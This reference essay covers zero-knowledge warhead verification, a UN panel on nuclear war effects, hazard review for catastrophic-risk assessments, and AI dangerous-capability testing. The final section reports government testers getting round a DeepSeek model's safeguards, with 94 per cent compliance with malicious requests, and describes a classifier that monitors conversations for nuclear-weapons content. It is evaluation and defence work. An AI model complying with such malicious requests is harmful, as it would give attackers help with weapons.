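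*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes two ways to test whether an object is a genuine nuclear warhead. An attribute test checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. The country that owns the object therefore knows exactly what a fake must contain to pass. A template test compares the object with a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. This test is harder to fool, but its measurements contain much more sensitive information.

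The usual proposal is an information barrier, a machine that takes the measurements, compares them and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the machine doesn't leak anything, and the inspector has to be sure that it doesn't always show green regardless of what is inside. Modern chips make this very difficult, because they have millions of parts too small to check with X-rays, and either side could have hidden something among them.

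A zero-knowledge test needs no barrier because nobody records the secret. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She has two buckets and says that each already contains 100 marbles minus that number. She empties one cup into each bucket, and Bob counts the marbles in each. If both buckets hold 100, he can believe that the cups matched without learning how many marbles were in them.

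### How the neutron test works

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies the same idea to neutrons. The host shines a beam of neutrons at the object. Some pass through and reach detectors on the other side, in a pattern that depends on the object's shape and materials. The detectors are tubes in which neutrons create tiny bubbles that people can count afterwards, so the detectors need no electronics.

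Before the inspection, the host secretly gives each detector a starting number of bubbles, called the preload. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 1,800 bubbles to one detector, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 5,000. The host preloads 3,200. If the object is genuine, the inspector will count

3,200 + 1,800 = 5,000

and learn nothing, because she already knew that a genuine object would give 5,000. If the host presents a fake that adds only 1,500, she will count 4,700.

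Neutrons arrive at random, so even a genuine object won't give exactly 5,000. The standard deviation, or typical spread, of such counts is the square root of their average, which here is about 71. A count of 4,700 is 300 too low, or about 4.2 standard deviations, and a genuine object would give a count that low only about once in 90,000 times. Even with 367 detectors, the number in one of the physicists' simulations, the chance that a genuine object would produce at least one count that low is only about 0.4 per cent.

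Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013) that the preload has to be random too. If the host always preloaded exactly 3,200, all the variation would come from the 1,800 neutrons that passed through the warhead, and the spread would be √1,800, or about 42. After enough inspections, the inspector could measure the spread, square it and recover the secret number. If the host also creates the preload with neutrons, the preload varies in the same way, and the total has a spread of √5,000 whatever the warhead is like.

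### Keeping the host honest

The host knows what is in the container, so it could give the fake a preload of its own. A detector with 3,500 bubbles would reach 5,000 after the fake added 1,500. To prevent this, the host must offer two sets of detectors and let the inspector choose which one to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test:

| | Preload of 3,200 | Preload of 3,500 |
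|---|---|---|
| Genuine reference adds 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Fake adds 1,500 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

The fake passes only if the inspector happens to match the detectors the way the host hoped, which she will do half of the time. Over five rounds, the host's chance of passing every time falls to 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, round this to 95 per cent confidence. If the host instead set both preloads to 3,350, the detectors would read 5,150 and 4,850, each about two standard deviations from the expected count. The inspector might attribute that to chance once, but not if it kept happening.

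In the 2013 simulation, the team replaced the tungsten in the British Test Object with lead. The team set the test so that 5 per cent of genuine objects would fail and need a second try. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best statistical test failed to detect the fake less than 1 per cent of the time.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on real objects made of steel and aluminium cubes. A copy of the reference object passed, and three fakes failed clearly. The result was less clear for a fourth fake, in which the team had replaced one steel cube with aluminium. A genuine object would give a result that unusual about 1.3 per cent of the time, so an inspector would have wanted to repeat the test. The experiment supports the basic idea, but metal cubes are much simpler than a warhead and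 contain no nuclear material.

### What the inspector still doesn't know

The test shows only that two objects match. A panel of specialists at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the method in 2014 and noted that all the objects could pass if they were equivalent to empty containers (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). The inspector therefore needs at least one warhead that she has another reason to believe is real.

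An inspector who needs a genuine warhead could take one from a missile on duty, since a country is unlikely to rely on missiles with fake warheads. The host might still have put a fake there in advance, so Marleau and colleagues suggest choosing several warheads at random and comparing them with each other. If a tenth of a large missile force carried fakes, the chance of picking five fakes in five random choices would be only 1 in 100,000. If she picked a mixture, the comparison would reveal the mismatch. This method works well for warheads on missiles, but not for types that the country keeps only in storage.

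A failed test can reveal secrets. If the neutron source didn't switch on, the detectors would still show 3,200, and the inspector could subtract that from 5,000. A slightly crooked container would reveal less, but small errors could add up over many inspections. The risk of exposure discourages the host from cheating, but an honest host could also lose secrets through an accident. The inspector may also want to see the equipment reject a fake to confirm that it works, and this test too could expose part of the preload.

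Shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles would hide which part of the object each count came from. Glaser and Goldston also suggest photographing the detectors on film and leaving the film undeveloped. The host could then check the detectors in private for leaks. If it found none, it would let the inspector count the bubbles and compare them with the photographs to make sure the host hadn't changed anything.

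In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part in it, because that person and the prover could have faked the record together. Marleau and colleagues note that other countries might likewise want to know that the host and the inspector weren't colluding. If Russia and the United States announced that they had verified the destruction of 500 warheads, an open panel would have to trust both of them. Two rivals are unlikely to lie for each other about this, but inspectors from a country on neither side would be better.

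No version of the test can detect a warhead that the host hasn't declared. A country could pass every inspection while hiding another hundred warheads. The results could give an assessor a reliable minimum for the number dismantled, but she would still need satellite images and other outside evidence to estimate how many remain.

### A barrier with 500 parts

Researchers are still developing information barriers. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built one from about 500 simple electronic parts, each big enough to examine or X-ray. It has no chips that run software. The circuit counts only the neutron signals that arrive within agreed periods and displays the total on a row of lights. The raw signal, which might contain secrets, passes through only 15 of the parts.

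The team used plates of highly enriched uranium as the genuine object and depleted uranium as the fake. The counts for the enriched plates agreed with each other and differed from those for the depleted plates. The barrier limits what an inspector sees but doesn't disguise it, so the team also put a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, which reports an earlier experiment, the inspector can work out at most the combined properties of such a foil and the object. That still gives her an upper limit for the object, though a thicker foil makes it less informative.

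Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could tamper with a part in the factory or on the way to the inspection, and that they haven't worked out how both sides would check the detector, cables and neutron source. New START has expired, so there is also no treaty to use the system for. Political agreement is the bigger obstacle, but negotiators could more easily propose a limit on warheads if a trusted way to check it already existed.

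In 2014 Glaser and colleagues suggested that similar methods might let people compare personal or confidential data without anyone reading it. This would be much harder for the records a risk panel wants. The neutron test works because a warhead is a physical object, and the host can't choose how neutrons pass through it. A log of false alarms contains whatever an officer wrote down, and a panel can't compare it with a log known to be genuine because it doesn't have one.

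## How an open intergovernmental panel could judge these risks

An open panel will have to rely on public sources for most of its evidence and state what it couldn't get. The United Nations already has a panel on the effects of nuclear war, and a published blueprint describes a panel for all global catastrophes. Neither has rules for handling classified evidence or information hazards.

### The UN panel on nuclear war

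The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War on 24 December 2024 and set out its terms in *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). The panel's twenty-one scientists are to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, and the Assembly will consider their report in 2027. They can commission new studies, including computer modelling. The Assembly encouraged governments to give the panel information but didn't oblige them to.

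The Assembly did not ask the panel how likely a nuclear war is, how one might start or what the warheads would hit. This avoids most of the secrecy, because the effect of a burning city's smoke on the climate doesn't depend on who planned the attack. But it also leaves out the likelihood of nuclear war, which UN officials discuss freely. In *Remarks at the First Meeting of the Independent Scientific Panel*, Izumi Nakamitsu (2025), the UN's disarmament chief, told the members that everyone could agree the risk of nuclear use was higher than at any time since the darkest days of the Cold War. The following April, in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, Nakamitsu (2026) said the risk was at its highest level ever and cited the Doomsday Clock, which is set by the judgement of experts chosen by a magazine. She may be right, but the panel has no mandate to assess that risk.

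The UN's last study of the subject, from 1988, concluded that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the global environment. Climate models have improved a great deal since then. Salisbury CND's *Discussion of the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026), which reprints a magazine item, reports that researchers now study limited wars between smaller arsenals as well as an all-out superpower war.

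The Assembly voted 136 to 3 for the new panel, with 29 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. France, Russia and Britain voted against it, and China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States, which had abstained in committee, didn't vote. France and Britain reportedly tried to get their NATO allies to vote against the panel (Reaching Critical Will, *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*), but Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Greece supported it, according to Diaz-Maurin (2024) in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*.

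In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, the British ambassador, David Riley, objected that the world had long known the facts, that a panel could not produce new evidence, and that its objectives were vague. His point about evidence is weak, because reviews of existing research are useful even without new evidence, this panel can commission studies, and researchers still disagree about how much smoke a burning city would produce. He also worried about the cost and hoped that voluntary contributions would cover it. Ireland and New Zealand, which had proposed the panel, paid for its members to hold their first session in person.

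All the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, according to the UN disarmament office's press release *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*. One works at Los Alamos and another at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They can't bring their employers' secret files, but they may notice when a public claim is badly wrong. Another member, Georgiy Stenchikov, has worked with the scientists who predict that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, which Los Alamos researchers dispute. No member worked at a Russian, Indian or Pakistani institution.

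Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, is also a member. He told reporters that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. His medical knowledge and experience are valuable, but he announced a conclusion before the panel had assessed the evidence, and a government that dislikes the report will probably quote him to discredit it.

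Ana María Cetto, the Mexican physicist who chairs the panel, described its early work to the Assembly in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (2025). The panel first met in September 2025 and split into three groups, on the physics of the explosions, the direct harm to people and ecosystems, and the knock-on effects on economies and governments. By April 2026 it had 20 members. That month it consulted governments and campaigners in New York, where civil society groups asked for regular contact between the panel and outside experts, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) lists another session scheduled for September in Geneva. Outsiders have also been preparing material, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers from a June workshop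 in Stockholm.

### A blueprint for every catastrophe

The proposed Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR) is much more ambitious. It would assess the likelihood and severity of any risk that could cause human extinction or the global collapse of civilisation. Volunteers would review published literature, as IPCC authors do, and would report disagreements instead of seeking consensus. The panel would summarise its reports every five years.

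The blueprint has no provision for classified evidence or information hazards. As at the IPCC, authors would have to check the quality of government reports themselves, which rules out most secret evidence. The panel would also publish all reviewers' comments without attribution. Anonymity protects the reviewers, but it does not make it any safer to publish a comment explaining why a paragraph is dangerous.

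Governments would endorse the main findings as a whole and the summary for policymakers line by line, as they do at the IPCC, but approval would need only 90 per cent of delegates. If all 193 UN members took part, 20 would have to object to block a line. The nine nuclear-armed states could not do that without allies, but NATO's 32 members could if they voted together.

The panel would also need 90 per cent approval to start a report, so 20 governments could block one on nuclear weapons. Whether abstentions count could decide the outcome. In the Assembly's vote on the nuclear war panel, 98 per cent of the countries that voted yes or no were in favour, but the share falls to 81 per cent if abstentions are counted. The blueprint excludes late votes but has no rule for abstentions.

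### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists published an open assessment of a biological danger that didn't yet exist. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, about 300 pages long, concluded that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and could spread widely. Nobody knew how to build one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. In a shorter article in *Science*, 38 authors recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

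The authors had to decide whether to publish a warning that was also an attention hazard. They had good reason to publish, because well-meaning scientists were already working towards mirror cells and silence wouldn't have stopped them. One author, Kate Adamala, had been doing this work and gave it up. The mousepox researchers published after they had made the modified virus, but this warning came while the hardest steps towards mirror cells were still unsolved. But the report will still be online when those steps become easier, so the authors were betting that the warning would lead to effective controls by then.

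Publishing the whole report also let other scientists criticise particular claims in its reasoning. Some replied that the danger was exaggerated and that restrictions could hold back useful research on mirror-image molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs. The authors had no government mandate and needed no delegate's approval, which probably made it easier to be blunt. An intergovernmental panel would have more authority but would be less free in what it could say.

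### Questions and scenarios

The design below is this reference's own proposal. It draws on the cases already described, and no panel has adopted it as a whole.

The panel should start with questions it can answer without classified information. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation is a good precedent. It was set up in 1955, when governments were testing nuclear weapons in the open air. The weapon designs were secret, but anyone could measure the fallout in soil and milk. The committee's assessments still support international safety standards, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reaffirms ASEAN support for UN radiation scientific committee*, although the committee had funding problems in October 2026.

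If answering a question would require secret information, the panel can often ask a conditional question instead. For example, it can estimate what would happen if 100 warheads hit cities without knowing how many a country would fire at them. Governments and scientists should agree on the scenarios before anyone runs a model. Otherwise a government can wait for the results and reject the assumptions behind any it dislikes.

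Readers easily mistake a scenario for a forecast. In October 2026, a commission of 37 experts for *The Lancet*, a medical journal, compared 17 threats to health, including nuclear war and biological weapons made with AI, by how many years of healthy life each could take away by 2100. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) gave the worst outcome in its headline. Another news report, *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026), had a similar headline but gave the low likelihood in its first sentence. A panel should state each number and the condition it depends on in the same sentence, so that it is harder to quote one without the other.

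### Ranges and expert judgement

The panel should give its estimates as ranges and explain what makes each one wide. It could get some of these ranges through expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for estimates. It would choose experts with different views, show them the same evidence and ask each for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer.

The panel would also ask experts test questions with known answers. An expert whose 90% ranges are about right should capture 18 answers out of 20 on average. If she captures only ten, her ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because an expert with accurate ranges would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tries. The panel could then give her estimates less weight. But an expert who does well on questions about past missile tests may still be unable to judge what a frightened leader would do.

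Averages can hide disagreement. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.1 per cent and five put it at 10 per cent. The ordinary average is about 5 per cent, a figure none of them believes, so the panel should publish all ten estimates.

A quick survey cannot replace this process. dpa-AFX's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* describes a UN survey in which 1,300 people rated 28 risks. Large-scale war rose 16 places in two years, while pandemics and biological threats fell out of the top ten in every region. A risk can fall in a ranking just because other worries have grown, but nothing obvious in those two years made pandemics much less dangerous. Respondents were probably reacting partly to the news.

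Some experts will have security clearances, and the classified material they have read will influence their estimates even if they never mention it. The panel could publish the estimates of cleared and uncleared experts separately. A large difference would suggest that the classified evidence matters, or that governments clear people with particular views.

### Reviewing drafts for hazards

People outside the author team should check each draft for information hazards before it goes to hundreds of other reviewers. Authors want to keep what they have worked hard on and may miss what an attacker would find most useful. The panel would also need to keep hazardous comments and earlier versions out of its public archive.

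The reviewers could leave a paragraph alone, make it more general, cut it, or move the details to managed access. The number of votes needed to restrict a paragraph makes a big difference. Suppose there are five reviewers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paragraph and an 80 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous one:

| Votes needed to restrict | Harmless paragraphs restricted | Dangerous paragraphs caught |
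|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 99.97% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 94% |

These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which won't be entirely true. A majority vote seems right for most of a report, since letting a single objection block a paragraph would remove two-fifths of the harmless text. But a majority vote would also miss 6 per cent of the dangerous paragraphs, which is too many when a paragraph might contribute to a pandemic. For those few paragraphs, one objection should be enough to hold a paragraph back until the reviewers have discussed it.

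Asterisks work well for marking where a government has removed a secret, but if the panel marked exactly where it removed an information hazard, it would show an attacker where to look. The panel could instead publish the number of cuts in each chapter.

### Recording refusals and citing intelligence

The panel should publish a list of the evidence it asked for and the replies it got. SAGO did something like this for the origins of COVID-19, and readers could see what its conclusion lacked. The panel should send the same request to every relevant government at the same time, so that a government doesn't look secretive merely because it was the only one asked. For each gap, the panel should also state how the missing evidence might change the estimate. The list might look like this, with invented replies:

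| Request | Replies | What the missing evidence could change |
|---|---|---|
| False missile warnings per decade, from nine governments | Two sent tables, seven refused | The count would rise, but the risk might rise or fall |
| Infections among laboratory staff, from 60 governments | 25 sent figures, 35 didn't answer | The count would rise |
| Computer code for a smoke model, from one laboratory | Refused | The estimate could move either way |

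As with China's market data, a refusal is not evidence of guilt, and a government may refuse everyone as a matter of policy.

The panel should treat a published intelligence report as evidence of what a government claims. It should name the agency and its stated level of confidence, and tell readers whether anyone on the panel saw the underlying evidence. It should also check whether several agencies are repeating one source, as happened with Curveball. If a claim affects an estimate, the panel should give the estimate with and without the claim. No finding should depend on secret intelligence alone.

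### A nuclear question: food after a regional war

Suppose the panel asks how far world food production would fall after a war between India and Pakistan. Existential Crunch notes that cooling would begin within weeks and peak two to three years after the war, so the panel should consider at least three years of harvests.

The only secrets that matter much are the targets and the number of warheads. The panel could agree on scenarios with 20, 100 and 250 warheads exploding in or next to cities. The National Academies used the lowest number, and the highest comes from the 2019 study they cited. India and Pakistan could object that none of these scenarios resembles their plans, and the panel would record the objection.

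Next the panel would ask experts how much smoke each explosion would send into the upper atmosphere. For illustration, suppose their answers range from 0.002 to 0.05 million tonnes:

| Warheads hitting cities | Smoke, low estimate | Smoke, high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 million tonnes | 1 million tonnes |
| 100 | 0.2 million tonnes | 5 million tonnes |
| 250 | 0.5 million tonnes | 12.5 million tonnes |

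The largest scenario uses 12.5 times as many warheads as the smallest, but within each scenario the high estimate of smoke is 25 times the low one. If the real figures are similar, research on how cities burn would narrow the range of smoke estimates more than access to a secret war plan would.

Several groups could then run the same amounts of smoke through different climate and crop models. The panel should invite Los Alamos to take part and ask for its code. It should be just as demanding with the group around Alan Robock, which has published much of the research predicting severe cooling. According to Existential Crunch, critics consider that group's assumptions too pessimistic. Fallout on farmland needs separate modelling. A 2026 conference abstract published by the German Physical Society (DPG) describes a method that estimates hour by hour where fallout lands, to within about a kilometre,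 and can be applied to war scenarios.

Hazard reviewers would have little to remove, but they should watch for any table that ranks named cities by how well they would burn. The climate models require only the total smoke and roughly where it rises as inputs, so the panel could publish figures by type of city without making the climate estimates less accurate.

A minister would get a conditional answer, such as the range of harvest losses if 100 warheads hit cities. Even without an estimate of how likely such a war is, this would help her decide how much grain to store, or whom to call if fighting breaks out.

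### A biological question: outbreaks from laboratory accidents

The panel might also ask how often accidents in laboratories start large outbreaks. There is public evidence to begin with. In 2004, for example, infected researchers at an institute in Beijing started a small outbreak of SARS. A simple estimate multiplies two quantities:

large outbreaks per year = infected workers per year × chance that an infection spreads widely

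Suppose, for illustration, that countries with good records have 10,000 people working with dangerous microbes, of whom five are infected each year. Other countries have 30,000 such workers and publish nothing. If experts think the infection rate there is between one and five times as high, they would estimate 15 to 75 infections a year in those countries and 20 to 80 worldwide. If each infection has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a large outbreak, the estimate ranges from 0.002 to 0.08 large outbreaks a year, or from one every 500 years to about one every 12 years.

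The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest. Perfect records of infections would reduce that to a factor of ten, because the chance that an infection spreads would still be uncertain. But the panel could give useful advice even if the range stayed this wide. A measure that halves the number of infections halves the risk whether the true figure is 0.002 or 0.08, as long as it prevents the most dangerous infections as often as the others.

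Hazard reviewers would have more to do here. A table of named laboratories, the microbes they hold and the weaknesses in their security would help a thief. Safety officers would find accident rates by type of laboratory and type of mistake almost as useful as that table.

An allegation about a secret laboratory would test the rule on intelligence. If the panel had existed in 1985, it would have reported the American accusation about Sverdlovsk, the Soviet denial, which blamed contaminated meat, and the refusal to release the hospital records. It could then have estimated the frequency of outbreaks with and without counting Sverdlovsk. That would have been less satisfying than a verdict, but better than treating the Soviet explanation as established fact.

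This method wouldn't work for deliberate attacks, because attackers choose what to do. The panel could still assess how quickly countries would detect and contain an outbreak, whatever its cause. It shouldn't publish a ranking of the microbes that a terrorist group might choose.

### Could states veto the panel?

Powerful states couldn't stop the UN from creating its nuclear war panel. The General Assembly's disarmament committee decides by majority vote, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion* points out. The resolution doesn't give governments a right to approve the panel's text, though a state such as France could object to it after publication.

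Even without a formal veto, states can weaken a panel by withholding data and money or by discouraging their scientists from joining. They can also ignore its report, which is easier if they never endorsed it. The IPCC's line-by-line approval is slow, but governments find it awkward to deny later what their own delegates accepted.

A reasonable compromise would let the authors publish the chapters on their own authority and ask governments to endorse only the summary. Each sentence of the summary would need the support of 90 per cent of governments, and objectors would be named. Under a unanimity rule, one mistaken objection can block a good sentence, whereas the 90 per cent rule would require 20. Objections come in groups because allies vote together, but 20 governments that publicly reject a sentence the scientists support will have to explain themselves, and the sentence would remain in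 the chapter.

### Would hazard review become censorship?

Hazard review is a form of censorship, and officials could use it to remove whatever embarrasses them. The panel could make this harder by choosing the reviewers itself, barring governments from instructing them, and letting them cut text only if it would help someone cause mass harm. Authors should be able to appeal to a second group of reviewers. The panel could keep the removed text in a sealed archive, review it again every five years, and name a body to take over the archive if the panel closes.

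These rules wouldn't let an outsider check whether a particular cut was justified. Readers would have to trust that two groups of reviewers hadn't both mistaken embarrassing information for dangerous information or given in to pressure. But a panel with no hazard review would require more trust, because its authors would decide privately what was safe, as most authors do now. The mirror bacteria report suggests that a panel can publish a great deal even about an extreme biological danger, so if reviewers started cutting a tenth of every chapter, there would be good reason to replace them.

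### Would leaving out secrets mislead readers?

The most serious objection is that a report based on only part of the evidence could be worse than no report. Readers might take a public estimate as complete, and a government could exploit this by releasing only the reassuring files. If the panel accepted those files uncritically, its reputation would make a biased sample seem trustworthy.

The panel can best protect itself by stating whether missing evidence probably makes each estimate too high or too low. A count of accidents from only the countries that publish them understates the world total. Secret files on escalation risk might reveal either more failures or more safeguards, so the panel should say that it doesn't know the direction of the error. When a government offers selected files, the panel can ask for the complete series they came from and decline to use the selected files if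 the government refuses.

The objection is correct for some questions. An open panel shouldn't estimate the chance that a particular country has a secret biological weapons programme, because the decisive evidence is probably hidden and the few public clues may be planted. It should list that question as one it can't answer. For the food and laboratory questions, much of the uncertainty comes from unfinished research, and waiting for governments to release their files would delay useful work without removing that uncertainty.

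## The same conflict in assessing dangerous AI capabilities

AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. People who assess biological or nuclear risk need the results, but the companies keep much of the evidence secret, and some of it could help an attacker.

### Evidence that companies own

States hold most of the secret evidence on nuclear weapons, while a few companies hold most of the evidence on AI. These companies have the unreleased models, the training data and the records of how people use and misuse their products. They can keep this material secret without a classification system by not publishing it.

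Unlike a government that hides its warhead count, a company has commercial reasons for secrecy as well as security reasons, and both often apply to the same document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

AI results also go out of date much faster. The American warhead total for 2023 is still roughly right, but an assessor can learn little about the models people use now from a test of a 2023 model. One advantage is that a company could often release its test results a year later, once better models have replaced the one it tested, whereas a target list may stay sensitive for decades. Training methods and dangerous test questions would need protection for longer than the results.

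Reporting that a model failed a safety test can be an information hazard. An evaluator who names the one model out of ten that gives useful help with a weapon tells attackers which model to use. If the company runs that model only on its own computers, it can fix the problem before the evaluator publishes, as the Paraphrase Project did with DNA-screening software. But no one can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

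Testing whether a model gives correct help with a weapon can itself be hazardous. Someone has to write the questions, know the right answers and mark the replies. The complete set of questions and marked answers could teach an attacker a good deal, even if the model scored badly.

### Testing Claude on nuclear questions

Anthropic couldn't properly test its models' nuclear knowledge on its own, because American law makes nuclear weapons data secret by default and the people who can grade the answers work for the government. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, started testing Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. In that environment, government experts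 could try to get dangerous information out of the model without revealing secrets to Anthropic.

After a year of testing, the two sides built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic describes how they did it:

- The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons, leaving out anything too secret for Anthropic's staff to see.
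- Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
- Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial conversations, some concerning and some harmless, from examples the NNSA had supplied.
- The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic used the agency's comments to improve it.

The artificial conversations kept Anthropic from seeing the classified knowledge behind the list and the NNSA from seeing what Claude's users had written.

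In the preliminary test, the classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of conversations correctly. It caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the conversations were concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300, so probably only about 80 were harmless.

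Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80. If it then checked 100,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects, of which ten were concerning, it would catch nine or ten of those but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on real conversations, it raised false alarms, including on conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also flagged test questions from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial conversations because the staff hadn't written their questions with the classifier in mind.

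The arrangement shows how a government can use secret knowledge without publishing it, but it is much less useful for estimating risk. The accuracy figures measure how well the classifier recognises a conversation, not how much Claude could have helped someone build a bomb, and neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the detailed results of the secret tests. Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers, who could use it without learning those results.

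### Hidden test questions

Biologists who test AI models usually choose between publishing harmless questions and hiding realistic ones. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, released in 2024, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and the developers removed those they thought too sensitive to publish. Anyone can run the test and check the answers, but a high score shows only that a model knows things a weapon-maker might also need to know.

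The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, is more realistic, with 322 questions about problems that come up in practical laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. Most readers cannot check these results because the full set of questions was kept from the public.

Hiding the questions also makes the test more reliable in one respect. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may have seen the answers to a public test. But outsiders can find mistakes in public questions. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an AI test, and estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the answers. Hidden questions need the same scrutiny, so their owners should let a second group of experts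 check them in confidence.

Even a perfect set of questions can't show what happens when a beginner tries to follow the model's advice. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a written test can't measure.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an experiment on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented part of the work of producing a virus.

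The main outcome was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks. Four people (5.2 per cent) did so in the AI group, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group.

The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but so few people in either group succeeded that it is weak evidence that the models gave no help. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time.

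The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal.

To guard against some common sources of bias, the researchers registered their plans in advance and had independent judges decide who had succeeded. They could publish their methods and results without giving readers instructions for making a dangerous virus, because the outcome was a count of people who completed each task. That makes the trial a good model for an open panel, which could cite it as it would a drug trial.

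The trial has other limits besides its size. Most participants had no strong reason to persist, while a real attacker might work for years. The trial also can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who may be more dangerous than beginners because they can already do the practical work. The paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the experiment ended, when newer models were already in use, so an assessor who cites it in 2027 will be describing models that hardly anyone uses. Repeating the trial every year with the same tasks would be expensive, but it would show whether AI's help is growing.

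### What government institutes publish

Governments have set up institutes that test AI models, often before the public can use them. These institutes see more than other outsiders do but publish only some of it. In May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported tests of five models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Some did about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. Withholding the models' names avoided telling attackers which to try, but it also spared the developers embarrassment and kept customers from using the results to choose a safer product.

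In September 2025 the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did name a model it found unsafe. When its testers tried to get round the safeguards of the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, it complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the same test. This helps people choose a model, though the American government has an obvious interest in a result that makes Chinese models look bad. The result may well be right, but it would be more convincing if the institute published equally frank comparisons of American companies.

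An institute that depends on companies for early access to their models has a reason to soften its criticism of them. A panel using these results should therefore ask for a list of every model an institute has tested, even if the institute withholds some scores.

### Rules on what a company may cut

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what safeguards it has. Some also publish risk reports on their models in general. Lawmakers have begun to require documents of this kind, and they let companies remove sensitive parts:

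| | What the public version may leave out | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Whatever the developer must hide to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep the full text for five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | "Appropriate redactions" for public safety, trade secrets, privacy and legally protected information | The state's attorney general, apart from anything federal law keeps secret |
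| The European Union's code of practice, July 2025 | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office |

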